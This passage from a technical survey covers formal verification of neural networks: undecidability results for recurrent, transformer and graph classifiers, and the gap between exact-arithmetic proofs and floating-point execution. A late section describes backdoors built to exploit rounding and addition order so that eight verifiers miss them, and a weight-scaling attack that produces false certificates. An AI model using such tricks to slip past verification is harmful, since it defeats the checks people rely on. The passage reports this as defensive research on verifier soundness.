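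Here too, the classifier is fair exactly if the two recurrent networks obtained by fixing g at 0 and at 1 are equivalent, meaning that they agree on every sequence. Chen and colleagues prove that equivalence is undecidable for recurrent networks that predict the next symbol of a text. In their proof, one network gives two symbols a probability of ½ each until a simulated machine halts, and at that step changes the probabilities to about 0.27 and 0.73. The other network always gives each symbol ½, so the two are equivalent exactly if the machine never halts.

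For global robustness, let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and call two sequences similar if they have the same length and differ by at most ε at each step. Their outputs may differ by at most δ. Consider a network whose output after the last element a is

(2δ/ε) · ReLU(a + halt − 1)

If the machine has not halted, the output is 0 for every sequence. If it has, the output is 2δ/ε times the last element a, so changing a by ε changes the output by 2δ. The network is therefore globally robust if and only if the machine never halts.

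Allowing a small tolerance does not make verification decidable for recurrent classifiers, although it does for sigmoid networks. Two similar sequences either always produce identical outputs or can produce outputs twice as far apart as permitted, so a verifier that could reliably distinguish the two cases would still solve the halting problem.

Local robustness is decidable if the reference sequence is given, because all the sequences being compared then have its length and the network can be unrolled to that length. The fixed length makes the problem decidable, not the fact that local robustness is a one-run property. Global robustness is a two-run property and is also decidable for one fixed length, whereas it is undecidable whether a network approves any sequence at all when the length is unlimited, even though this question involves only one run.

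For pushdown programs, properties of a single run are decidable, but properties of two runs are undecidable because the second run adds a second stack. A recurrent network can hold two counters in a single hidden state, and a counter is a stack with only one kind of symbol. One run of a recurrent network therefore already has the power that a pushdown program has only across two runs.

### Searching for violations by length

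Although fairness is undecidable here, an algorithm can find a violation whenever one exists. It unrolls two copies of the ReLU network for length 1, runs a complete verifier on them, and repeats this for lengths 2, 3 and so on. Each check finishes, so if the classifier is unfair, the search eventually finds a pair of applicants who show it, with histories as short as possible. If the classifier is fair, the search never ends, so it cannot prove fairness.

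Every sound verifier fails to certify some fair networks. If one eventually certified every fair network, an algorithm could run it alongside the search for violations. One of the two would always finish, which would contradict the undecidability of fairness for these classifiers.

No computable function of the network's size bounds the length of the shortest violation, so the search cannot stop at a length calculated in advance. If such a bound existed, checking every input up to that length would decide whether a violation exists, which no algorithm can do for all networks. Chen and colleagues similarly prove that no computable function of a recurrent language model's size bounds the length of its most probable text, even if the probabilities of all finite texts add up to 1.

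These theorems concern the class of all recurrent ReLU networks. A particular trained network may still have a short proof that covers every length.

### Invariants

Such a proof usually relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Suppose the bank changes the savings network so that it gradually forgets old records:

hₜ = ReLU(½hₜ₋₁ + aₜ − 0.1g)

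If two applicants have the same savings and different values of g, their hidden states differ by at most 0.2. This invariant holds at the start, when the difference is 0. If the difference is at most 0.2 before some month, it is at most ½ · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.2 afterwards, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. The scores therefore differ by at most 0.2 for histories of any length, and a verifier only has to check one month.

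The proof works because the weight ½ shrinks old differences faster than g adds new ones. The original savings network has a weight of 1, so its differences can grow without limit. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) uses a related idea to certify robustness, bounding how much the output can change relative to a change in the input.

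RnnVerify, the tool by Jacoby and colleagues, searches for invariants automatically, but its invariants concern single runs. They bound the value each hidden neuron carries over from the previous step by a multiple of the number of steps so far. In one of the paper's examples, hₜ = ReLU(hₜ₋₁ + aₜ), the inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the tool has to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is

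hₜ₋₁ ≤ 3(t − 1)

At the first step, both sides are 0. If the bound holds at step t, then hₜ is at most 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t, so the bound also holds at the next step. After five steps the output is at most 15.

RnnVerify checks the last two claims on a single copy of the network. It replaces the remembered value with an ordinary input that may take any value the invariant allows, adds the step number as another input, and passes the result to Marabou. If the invariant fails, the tool loosens the bound. If the invariant holds but is too weak to prove the property, the tool tightens it. When several remembered values influence each other, the tool solves a mixed-integer program to find candidate bounds for all of them together.

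Jacoby and colleagues tested RnnVerify in 2020 on six networks that identify speakers from voice samples. Each network had about 220 neurons, only a few of them with memory. The tests used 25 inputs and lengths from 2 to 20 steps, for a total of 2,850 queries. RnnVerify proved 1,919 of them (67%), with a median time of 5.39 seconds, and left 931 undecided. It proved fewer at greater lengths because its bounds grow with every step, while the neurons' real values usually do not. On a smaller network, it solved a query with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, whereas an older tool based on unrolling had not finished after 24 hours.

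The certificates cover less than the success rate may suggest. Each reference input was a single vector repeated at every step, unlike real speech. Each query checked only whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the most likely one, and left out the other 18 speakers. Each query also set a maximum sequence length, so none of the results covers sequences of every length.

### Refining bounds at the right time step

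More recent tools mostly improve the bounds on an unrolled network. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) improves the shape of the approximation. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) keeps an existing method for linear bounds and adds a way to choose which neurons to split.

Splitting matters more in recurrent networks than in feed-forward ones of the same width, because an error in the bounds at an early step passes through every later step. Lin and Hong's verifier works as follows:

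1. It computes linear bounds for all time steps. If the lowest possible score of the original class exceeds the highest possible score of every other class, the sequence is robust.
2. Otherwise, it collects the neurons whose input may be either negative or positive. It ranks them with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to a score, and keeps the top five.
3. It splits these neurons one at a time, starting with the earliest time step, and recomputes the later bounds in each case. The sequence is robust if the proof succeeds in every case. If the tool runs out of permitted splits, it reports "unknown".

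In the paper's example, the first attempt fails because the bounds overlap: the original class scores at least 0.18 and a competitor at most 0.21. Splitting one neuron at the first time step produces two cases. The original class's lower bound rises to 0.23 in one and 0.27 in the other, while the competitor's upper bound falls to 0.19 and 0.17, which proves robustness. The tool splits a ReLU at zero, where its slope changes. It can split a sigmoid or tanh at the point that leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower bounds.

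Lin and Hong tested networks on small photographs from CIFAR10, cut into sequences of 8 to 32 steps, and on handwritten digits recorded as 30 to 45 pen strokes. For the first 50 examples in each data set, they increased the permitted change by 0.001 at a time until the linear bounds alone failed, then tried refinement at that size. The table gives the number of examples, out of 50, for which refinement succeeded in networks with 64 hidden neurons.

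| Data | Time steps | ReLU | tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 32 | 30 |
| CIFAR10 | 12 | 26 | 15 |
| CIFAR10 | 24 | 12 | 11 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 12 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Pen strokes | 35 | 6 | 4 |
| Pen strokes | 40 | 7 | 2 |
| Pen strokes | 45 | 3 | 6 |

Refinement helps less as sequences get longer, because a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the accumulated error. A success in the table may also be a small gain. It means only that refinement certified the first size at which the linear bounds failed, typically 0.001 above the last size they could certify.

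The method also works on small LSTMs, widely used recurrent networks whose sigmoid and tanh gates control what information they carry over between time steps. For LSTMs with 8 hidden neurons, refinement succeeded on 38 of the 49 examples that needed it at two time steps, but on only 15 of 50 at seven.

Lin and Hong describe their procedure as sound but incomplete. It verifies local robustness around a given sequence, which fixes the length. For ReLU networks, a complete verifier with enough time could therefore decide every case that the procedure leaves "unknown".

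## Transformers and graph networks with inputs of any size

A recurrent network compresses its whole input into one hidden state, while a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for every position in a text and passes information between positions. A graph network does the same for the nodes of a graph. Transformers and graph networks both accept inputs of any size, and with exact arithmetic both can check the steps of an arbitrary computation, so verifying them is undecidable in general. Transformers lose this ability with fixed-width arithmetic, and some graph networks lose it when the number of neighbours per node is limited.

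### Attention

A transformer first turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector that depends on the token and its position. Each layer then updates these vectors using attention. For position i, an attention head scores every position j by taking the dot product of a vector computed from position i and one computed from position j. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes the weighted average of all positions' vectors to position i. A ReLU network then processes each position separately. A transformer encoder, the kind used for classification, classifies the input using the final vector at one position, usually the last.

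Real transformers compute attention weights with softmax. Theorists often replace it with hard attention, which gives weight only to the highest scores. In an example from Bollig, the scores are 3, 7, 4 and 7. Average-hard attention gives weights of 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and leftmost-hard attention gives 0, 1, 0 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.009, 0.484, 0.024 and 0.484.

### Texts of a fixed length

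Only finitely many texts have at most n tokens, so a program can run the encoder on all of them, or on all pairs of similar ones. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the one-run question of whether an encoder accepts any text at all. With a length limit, this is decidable for every class of encoders whose outputs a program can compute. For sufficiently expressive encoders, it is NP-complete if n is written in unary and NEXPTIME-complete if n is written in binary. NEXPTIME is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. Trying every text is impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens.

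The inputs can also be real numbers, as in vision transformers or when a property allows small changes to the word vectors. The dot products then multiply unknowns. For example, if two positions hold the single numbers x₁ and x₂ and the scores are plain products, then with hard attention position 2 selects position 1 if x₁x₂ > x₂². Linear real arithmetic cannot express this condition, but Tarski's logic, which includes multiplication, can. Since hard attention only selects and averages vectors, the rest of the network stays linear in each case. Fairness and robustness are therefore decidable at any fixed length, whether the property involves one copy of the encoder or two.

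With softmax, the weight of position 1 is e^(x₁x₂) / (e^(x₁x₂) + e^(x₂²)). The method for a single layer of exponentials fails here because replacing each input by its exponential does not turn e^(x₁x₂) into a polynomial. Decidability follows only if Tarski's exponential function problem has a positive answer.

### How an encoder can check a computation

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that, without a limit on input length, satisfiability is undecidable for the kind of encoder theorists usually study. Their proof uses a tiling puzzle whose solution is a triangle with one tile in row 0, two in row 1, three in row 2 and so on. The rules specify the first and last tiles and which tiles may be next to or above each other. Row r can represent a program's memory after r steps, and the rules can force each row to follow from the previous one. A valid triangle then exists if and only if the program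 halts.

The encoder receives the tiles row by row as one long text. Neighbours in a row are also neighbours in the text, but the tile directly below one in row r is r + 1 positions further on. The encoder therefore has to calculate the row from the position number. Here is how it does this for position 4, with positions, rows and columns numbered from zero:

1. The position encoding gives each position j its number and the sum 0 + 1 + … + j. For the first five positions, the sums are 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10.
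2. In the first layer, position 4 gives equal weight to all positions whose sum is at most 4, which are positions 0, 1 and 2. It averages a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere, and gets ⅓.
3. In the second layer, the score of position j is −|⅓(j + 1) − 1|, which is highest at j = 2. The tile is therefore in row 2. The sum stored at position 2 is 3, so the tile is in column 4 − 3 = 1.
4. In the third layer, three attention heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile below, which is at position 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A ReLU network outputs a positive number if the tiles break a rule.
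5. The fourth layer averages these errors over the whole text. The encoder accepts if the average is zero.

This construction needs hard attention, which can select a single position however long the text is. It also needs a position encoding that supplies the sums, and attention scores that pass through a small ReLU network after the dot product. The numbers grow only polynomially with the text's length, so each text needs only finite precision, and the problem remains undecidable if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length.

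The 2024 paper did not settle whether satisfiability is decidable for encoders with softmax attention. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that it is undecidable for these encoders too, even with two attention layers and no information about word order. Their encoders make all attention scores equal, so softmax weights every position equally and attention computes a plain average.

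An encoder can multiply letter counts using only averages. For example, the text "aaabb" with an end marker has six tokens. Averaging a number that is 1 at every b and 0 elsewhere gives the frequency of b, 2/6. A ReLU layer then keeps this value at every a and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. The new average is 3 · (2/6) / 6 = (3 · 2)/6², the product of the two letter counts divided by a known power of the length. By repeating this, an encoder can test whether the letter counts solve a given polynomial equation. The encoder accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution in natural numbers, which no algorithm can decide for every equation. The exponentials cancel out in this proof, so the result does not depend on Tarski's problem.

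Encoders can learn such nonlinear counting, at least approximately. *The Counting Power of Transformers* reports training softmax encoders to recognise texts in which the number of b's is at most the k-th power of the number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. Their accuracy was at least 99% on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters.

### What a fixed number of bits changes

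Both undecidability proofs need numbers that become more precise as the text grows. With a fixed number of bits, position numbers eventually repeat or stay at the largest value, and a frequency such as 1/n rounds to the same value for all large n. The encoder then cannot find the tile in the next row of a large triangle.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* proves that the problem is decidable for such encoders, with either softmax or hard attention. If the position encoding is periodic, the problem is in NEXPTIME, because any encoder that accepts a text also accepts one of at most exponential length. The proof cuts a long text into blocks as long as the period and records the partial results of every attention head after each block. Only finitely many records are possible, so some record repeats if the text is long enough. Removing the blocks between the two occurrences leaves the output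 unchanged, and the remaining tokens keep their position encodings because the removed length is a multiple of the period. With arbitrary position encodings, the problem is still decidable but NEXPTIME-hard.

*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies encoders in which each position copies the vector of exactly one other position. Such an encoder never computes averages, so only finitely many values can occur in it, even if its weights are arbitrary rational numbers. The paper translates each encoder into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger. Satisfiability and equivalence (whether two encoders accept the same texts) are both EXPSPACE-complete for these encoders, which means that deciding them can take exponential memory. Both results carry over to arithmetic with a fixed number of bits if the order of the additions is also fixed.

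These encoders can look back to the most recent position with a certain property, which lets them check very large counters. For each n, there is an encoder of size polynomial in n whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2ⁿ) tokens. For n = 6, this lower bound is about 18 quintillion tokens, so testing would never find an accepted text.

### Texts that differ in one name

Suppose a classifier reads job references, and A and B are applicants' names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds. The classifier is fair with respect to these names if replacing one occurrence of A with B never changes its decision, whatever the rest of the text is.

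The reduction from reachability to fairness works for softmax encoders with unlimited precision. Such an encoder can test whether the letter counts of a text solve a polynomial equation. If A and B are new tokens that the equation ignores, the classifier can be built to accept a text only if the counts solve the equation and the text contains at least one A. The classifier is then unfair exactly if the equation has a solution, so fairness over texts of all lengths is undecidable, even with two attention layers. The same argument applies to robustness if A and B are synonyms.

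Fairness is decidable for the encoders of Bergsträßer and colleagues, by a short argument that is not in their paper. Let φ be the LTL formula for the encoder, and write the text with a gap in place of the name. One copy of φ treats the gap as A and the other treats it as B. The classifier is unfair exactly if some text with a gap satisfies one copy but not the other. This is an LTL satisfiability problem over a single text, so fairness can be decided in exponential memory, like satisfiability. The same self-composition is used to handle "for all" formulas on finite-state systems.

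In practice, one name may be a single token and another may be three, which shifts every later token. The problem remains decidable because these encoders also translate into finite automata. An algorithm can run two automata on the same text, except at the gap, where it feeds the tokens of A to one and the tokens of B to the other.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove decidability only for single texts. Their cutting argument should extend to pairs of texts if both names have the same number of tokens, because one can then record the partial results for both texts and remove the same blocks from each.

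Models that generate text are harder to verify. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that softmax transformers can simulate any program if they may write intermediate steps before answering. With no limit on these steps, no algorithm can determine for every model and prompt whether the model ever reaches a given answer. Comparing a model's answers to two given prompts is therefore also undecidable in general. A deployed model has a maximum text length and a fixed number of bits, so its behaviour is decidable in principle, but there are far too many prompts to try them all.

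### Statistical certificates for language models

Most evidence about counterfactual bias in language models comes from tests. *Compared to What?* (2026) lists benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, that compare a model's outputs on prompts differing only in demographic attributes. It notes that this method relies on the unstated assumption that the attribute causes any difference in output. But the output may also change after a name change that has no demographic meaning, so a useful test needs to include such name changes for comparison.

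A language model's answers to two prompts may also differ because of randomness, since the model can answer even the same prompt differently each time. *Compared to What?* describes recent work that removes this cause by using the same random choices for both prompts. The prompt and the random choices together then determine the output, as the input alone does for an ordinary classifier.

Random sampling can give a statistical certificate. If a model treats both prompts alike in all of 1,000 pairs drawn at random from a specified distribution, then, with 95% confidence, it treats the two prompts differently in fewer than 0.3% of pairs in that distribution. If the true rate were 0.3% or more, the chance of finding no such pair in a sample of 1,000 would be at most 5%.

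A sampling result allows for some unfair pairs, has a known chance of being wrong, and covers only the distribution the sample came from, so it does not prove fairness. However, sampling needs only the model's outputs, so it works for models far too large for any complete verifier.

A reduction in bias on a benchmark is even weaker evidence. *COFT* (2026) presents a method that changes how a model chooses its next token. On six bias datasets, the method reduced measured bias in LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct by 20–40% compared with the strongest other method tested. These figures apply to the benchmark prompts and do not bound how often the models treat other prompts differently.

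### Graph networks

A bank may also classify customers by their connections, for example to detect fraud from a graph of payments. In a message-passing network, every node starts with a vector of attributes. Each layer adds up the vectors of a node's neighbours and passes the sum, together with the node's own vector, through a ReLU network. A node classifier classifies a node from its final vector. A graph classifier adds up the final vectors of all nodes and classifies the whole graph from their sum.

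*Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that reachability is undecidable for graph classifiers if the graphs can have any size. The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, the puzzle with two dictionaries from the previous section. In one of the paper's examples, the pairs of strings are (aab, aa), (b, abb) and (ba, bb). Taking pairs 1, 3, 1 and 2 in that order and joining their first strings gives "aabbaaabb", and joining their second strings gives the same result.

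A graph can represent this solution as two chains of nodes, one for each spelling, with extra nodes and edges that link the corresponding strings. Each node checks its own neighbourhood and outputs zero if it is correct and a positive number otherwise. Because no output is negative, the outputs cannot cancel out, so their sum over all nodes is zero exactly when the whole graph represents a solution. A single message-passing layer is enough, since the final sum combines the local checks.

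Robustness is also undecidable for these classifiers when it is defined as the one-run property that every graph in an infinite set receives a given class. No algorithm can always determine whether this property holds. The result does not affect the usual form of local robustness, which allows a limited number of changes to one given graph, because the size of the graphs is limited.

Fairness is also undecidable, by the same reduction as for texts. Here the classifier accepts a graph only if the graph represents a solution and has at least one node whose sensitive attribute is 1.

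Node classifiers are easier to verify because information travels only one edge per layer. With k layers, the decision depends only on nodes at most k edges away. If every node has at most d neighbours, there are finitely many possible neighbourhoods, ignoring attribute values. Sälzer and Lange unfold each neighbourhood into a tree. This gives the same output because each node receives only sums, which don't show whether two paths lead back to the same neighbour. For each tree, they write the computation as an ordinary ReLU network and run a complete verifier. Reachability and robustness are therefore decidable for graphs of any size. However, the ReLU networks can become large. With three layers and ten neighbours per node, a tree can have 911 nodes.

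The method also works for pairs of inputs. To check whether a customer's own sensitive attribute affects the decision, a verifier can compare two copies of the same tree that differ only in that attribute. For global robustness, it can let all the attributes differ slightly between the copies. If a few edges may also differ, there are still only finitely many pairs of neighbourhoods to check.

Sälzer and Lange point out that reachability becomes undecidable for node classifiers too if the limit on neighbours is dropped and every permitted graph has a node connected to all the others, because that node can collect all the errors. *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises later results by Benedikt and co-workers on deciding whether any graph satisfies a given network. For ReLU networks, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete on directed graphs and undecidable on undirected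 ones. If the neurons' outputs are capped, it is PSPACE-complete on both.

As with transformers, fixed-width arithmetic makes verification of graph networks decidable. In *Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete*, Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard (2025) prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for any reasonable activation function. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) shows that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME for fixed-width networks that can also sum the vectors of all nodes, the operation that made verification undecidable for exact graph classifiers.

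## Networks as they run on floating-point hardware

Hardware stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so a classifier with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states. Every HyperLTL formula about such a classifier is therefore decidable in principle, including fairness over sequences of any length. But the hardware rounds most results, so a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the network as it runs.

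### Finite, but too large to search

The undecidability proof for recurrent classifiers represents a counter n as 2⁻ⁿ. In float32, the common 32-bit format, the smallest positive number is 2⁻¹⁴⁹, so the stored value becomes 0 at the 150th increment at the latest. Each decrement doubles the stored value, which leaves 0 unchanged, so the count cannot be recovered and the network can no longer simulate arbitrary programs.

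To check fairness, the HyperLTL procedure for finite-state systems has to explore pairs of states. A recurrent network that stores 100 numbers of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ states (about 10⁹⁶³), so there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ pairs. The search needs only a polynomial amount of memory, but it could take longer than any computer will ever run.

Trying every input is feasible only for very small components, such as a function of one float32 number, which has about 4.3 billion inputs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) used brute force to establish the correct answers for activation functions in a benchmark of C programs. One of these functions is SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x grows over the real numbers. In float32, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.0000029 gives about 0.9374999, because adding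 1 to this input rounds the denominator up. Rounding alone therefore violates monotonicity, a property that compares two runs of the function.

### Quantized networks

Small devices often run quantized networks, whose numbers may have only 4 to 8 bits. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard if the specification can apply "and", "or" and "not" to individual bits.

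The proof encodes statements such as "for every p there is a q that differs from p", where p and q are true or false. The bits of one number, 01, are the possible values of p. The network's input supplies a second number, whose bits are the matching choices of q, in this case 10. A single bitwise formula checks both cases at once. With k "for all" variables, the numbers need 2ᵏ bits, but writing down the width 2ᵏ takes only about k binary digits, so a short problem can involve exponentially long numbers.

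Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, worked out when this happens:

| What the verifier receives | Linear specifications | Bit-level specifications |
|---|---|---|
| A network already rounded to its format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights and a floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

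In the last row of the table, the bit-level problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of exponent bits is constant. Henzinger and colleagues had attributed the extra hardness to the quantized networks, but Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specifications. The table shows that the extra hardness requires both bit-level specifications and a number format given separately from the network.

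For a network already rounded to its number format, a pair of inputs that violates fairness is a short certificate of unfairness, because running the network on both takes polynomial time. The earlier reduction from reachability to fairness also works in fixed-point arithmetic with enough bits. Verifying individual fairness is therefore coNP-complete for these networks, as it is for exact ReLU networks.

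Quantized networks can still be harder to verify in practice. Rounding turns a ReLU's two straight pieces into many flat steps, which makes linear programming inefficient. Henzinger and colleagues instead translated a 6-bit digit classifier with 52,650 parameters into a formula about bits, and simplified the formula by computing the range of values each neuron can take. Their tool settled local robustness for all 99 images at the smallest radius they tested, and for 54 of 97 at the largest. An earlier translation, run with the same underlying solver, settled 92 of the 99 and 1 of the 97.

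### When rounding changes the decision

Suppose a classifier scores "approve" as 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 and "decline" as 0.6, and declines if the scores are tied. In exact arithmetic, the scores are tied, so the classifier declines. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, so the classifier approves. Adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6, so the classifier declines.

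Errors can be much larger when big numbers cancel out. Float32 cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1 and rounds it to 2²⁴. Suppose a credit classifier computes the score

a + 2²⁴g − 2²⁴g

from left to right, where a is income and g is a sensitive attribute coded as 0 or 1, and approves applicants with a score of at least 0.5. In exact arithmetic, g cancels out, so a verifier can correctly prove that the classifier is fair. In float32, an applicant with a = 1 and g = 0 scores 1, but one with a = 1 and g = 1 scores 0. The classifier is fair on paper and unfair on the computer.

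The order of additions can depend on the software library, the hardware and how many inputs the computer processes together. If the order varies between executions, one input can have several possible runs, and a guarantee for all runs must cover each of them. Even the same applicant could then receive two different decisions.

### Verifiers misled by rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR10. They searched for false certificates in three steps:

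1. They darkened an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it as robust.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the image closest to another class.
3. They made tiny random changes to the resulting image until rounding moved it into the other class.

In "Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error", Jia and Rinard found false robustness certificates for several PyTorch implementations of verified networks. They had to search separately for each implementation because each rounds differently. They also constructed a network for which CROWN, an incomplete verifier, gave a wrong result.

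In 2021, Zombori and co-authors built a network with a backdoor that rounding errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver could hide. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested newer tools on this network in *No Soundness in the Real World*. MN-BaB and RefinePoly missed the backdoor, as did MIPVerify, but DeepPoly, DeepZ and two tools from the CROWN family detected it.

Szász and colleagues then built backdoors that depend on how the deployed network does its arithmetic. They added a neuron to a digit classifier that computes ω + 1 − ω, where ω is 2²⁴ to target float32 or 2⁵³ to target 64-bit arithmetic. The result is 0 at the targeted precision and 1 at higher precision, and it determines whether the network misclassifies its inputs. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another backdoor depended on the order of additions. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, processing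 one image at a time instead of ten reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

All eight verifiers in the study missed both the precision backdoor and the hardest order-based backdoor, which adds 512 ones, then ω, then −ω. Adding from left to right gives 512, but if ω comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the sum is 0. None of the environments in the study triggered this backdoor, although other orders of addition would.

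Some of these verifiers account for rounding, but only to make sure that their bounds contain the exact output. Such bounds also contain the rounded output if the network adds numbers in the same order as the verifier, but they may not if the order differs.

There is still no general way to verify networks as they run in floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NNV among the tools that assume exact arithmetic. Software verifiers can instead analyze a network's C code, including its rounding. But when Manino and colleagues ran eight of them on 912 programs, the tools gave correct answers for 11% on average and wrong ones for 3%.

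### A certifier with verified code

Programming errors can also make a verifier wrong. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, therefore wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language whose tools prove that a program meets its specification. They based its design on work by Leino and co-workers, whose program had three flaws that could produce false certificates. One was a mistake in rescaling numbers. To exploit it, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubled those in the next. The earlier program then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust, but they found counterexamples for 8,682 images it had certified.

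The certifier uses a Lipschitz bound L for each pair of classes. If m(x) is the difference between their scores, L must satisfy

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

This property compares two runs of the network and is closely related to global robustness. Once the program has computed L, it can certify that an input is robust within Euclidean distance ε by checking that the highest score exceeds every other score by more than Lε.

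The program computes L by multiplying together the most each layer can stretch a vector. Leino's program estimated these factors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a single vector and approaches the true value from below. An estimate that is too low makes the network seem less sensitive than it is, so the program can issue false certificates. Tobler and colleagues replaced power iteration with Gram iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its own transpose and approaches the true value from above.

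For example, a matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has a stretch factor of 2. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 1.997. Gram iteration gives 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001. Because Gram iteration approaches the stretch factor from above, stopping it early may yield fewer certificates but cannot produce false ones.

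The Dafny proof covers both the code that computes L and the code that checks each output. It assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra without proof. Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on three image classifiers:

| Data | Radius ε | Accuracy | Certified robust | Certified and correct | Time to compute L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
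| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Checking an output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The certified shares are at most 0.3 percentage points below those from Leino's unverified program.

The certifier avoids rounding in its own calculations by using exact fractions, but its theorem also assumes that the network computes exactly, which deployed networks do not. Murray found 30 false certificates for each of the three networks, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii in the table, a search among the certified test images found no false certificates.

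An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to cancel the effect. Accuracy barely changed, and the exact-arithmetic check still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the usual radius. At least 24 of these certificates were false in float32. The same attack on the CIFAR-10 network produced at least 370 false certificates.

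### A safety margin for two rounded runs

A two-run property compares two computed outputs, each with its own rounding error, and the errors may have opposite signs. If no computed score differs from its exact value by more than η, rounding can increase the difference between two scores by up to 2η. To guarantee that computed scores differ by at most δ, a verifier can prove a limit of δ − 2η for the exact network. For example, if δ = 0.1 and η = 0.001, a limit of 0.098 is enough.

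Requiring equal classes rules out such a margin near the decision threshold, but the version for confident decisions can include one. Suppose this version applies when one input's computed lead exceeds τ, and let η now be the largest rounding error in a lead. Then it is enough to prove that in the exact network, whenever one input leads by more than τ − η, every similar input has the same class and leads by more than η.

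Murray's new certifier uses a safety margin of this kind for local robustness. It certifies an input x if, for every competing class,

computed lead at x − Lε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. Subtracting E₁ from the computed lead at x gives a lower bound on the exact lead there. Subtracting Lε as well gives a lower bound on the exact lead at any input within ε, and subtracting E₂ too gives one on the computed lead at that input. The certifier calculates both error bounds layer by layer, from how much each layer magnifies earlier errors and how much new error it adds. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the format. The error bounds hold for any order of additions, but the computer-checked proof covers only one order.

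For MNIST, the safety margin reduced the certified share only from 95.74% to 95.50%. For CIFAR-10, it reduced the share from 46.12% to 18.90%, mainly because the inputs are large relative to the permitted change. Measuring the rounding error at x with a 64-bit run, and using the same run to tighten E₂, raised the CIFAR-10 share to 32.95%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the error bounds were too large for the certifier to certify anything. The certifier also rejected every known false certificate, including those for the altered networks.

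Murray proved the mathematics in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program. The Dafny certifier's code is verified, but its theorem does not account for rounding in the network.

Global robustness and individual fairness have no reference input at which to measure the rounding error, so the error bound has to hold over the whole input space. Murray's layer-by-layer calculation can give such a bound if the input space is bounded and the calculation starts from the largest possible input, but the safety margin may be much wider than one calculated for a single reference input.
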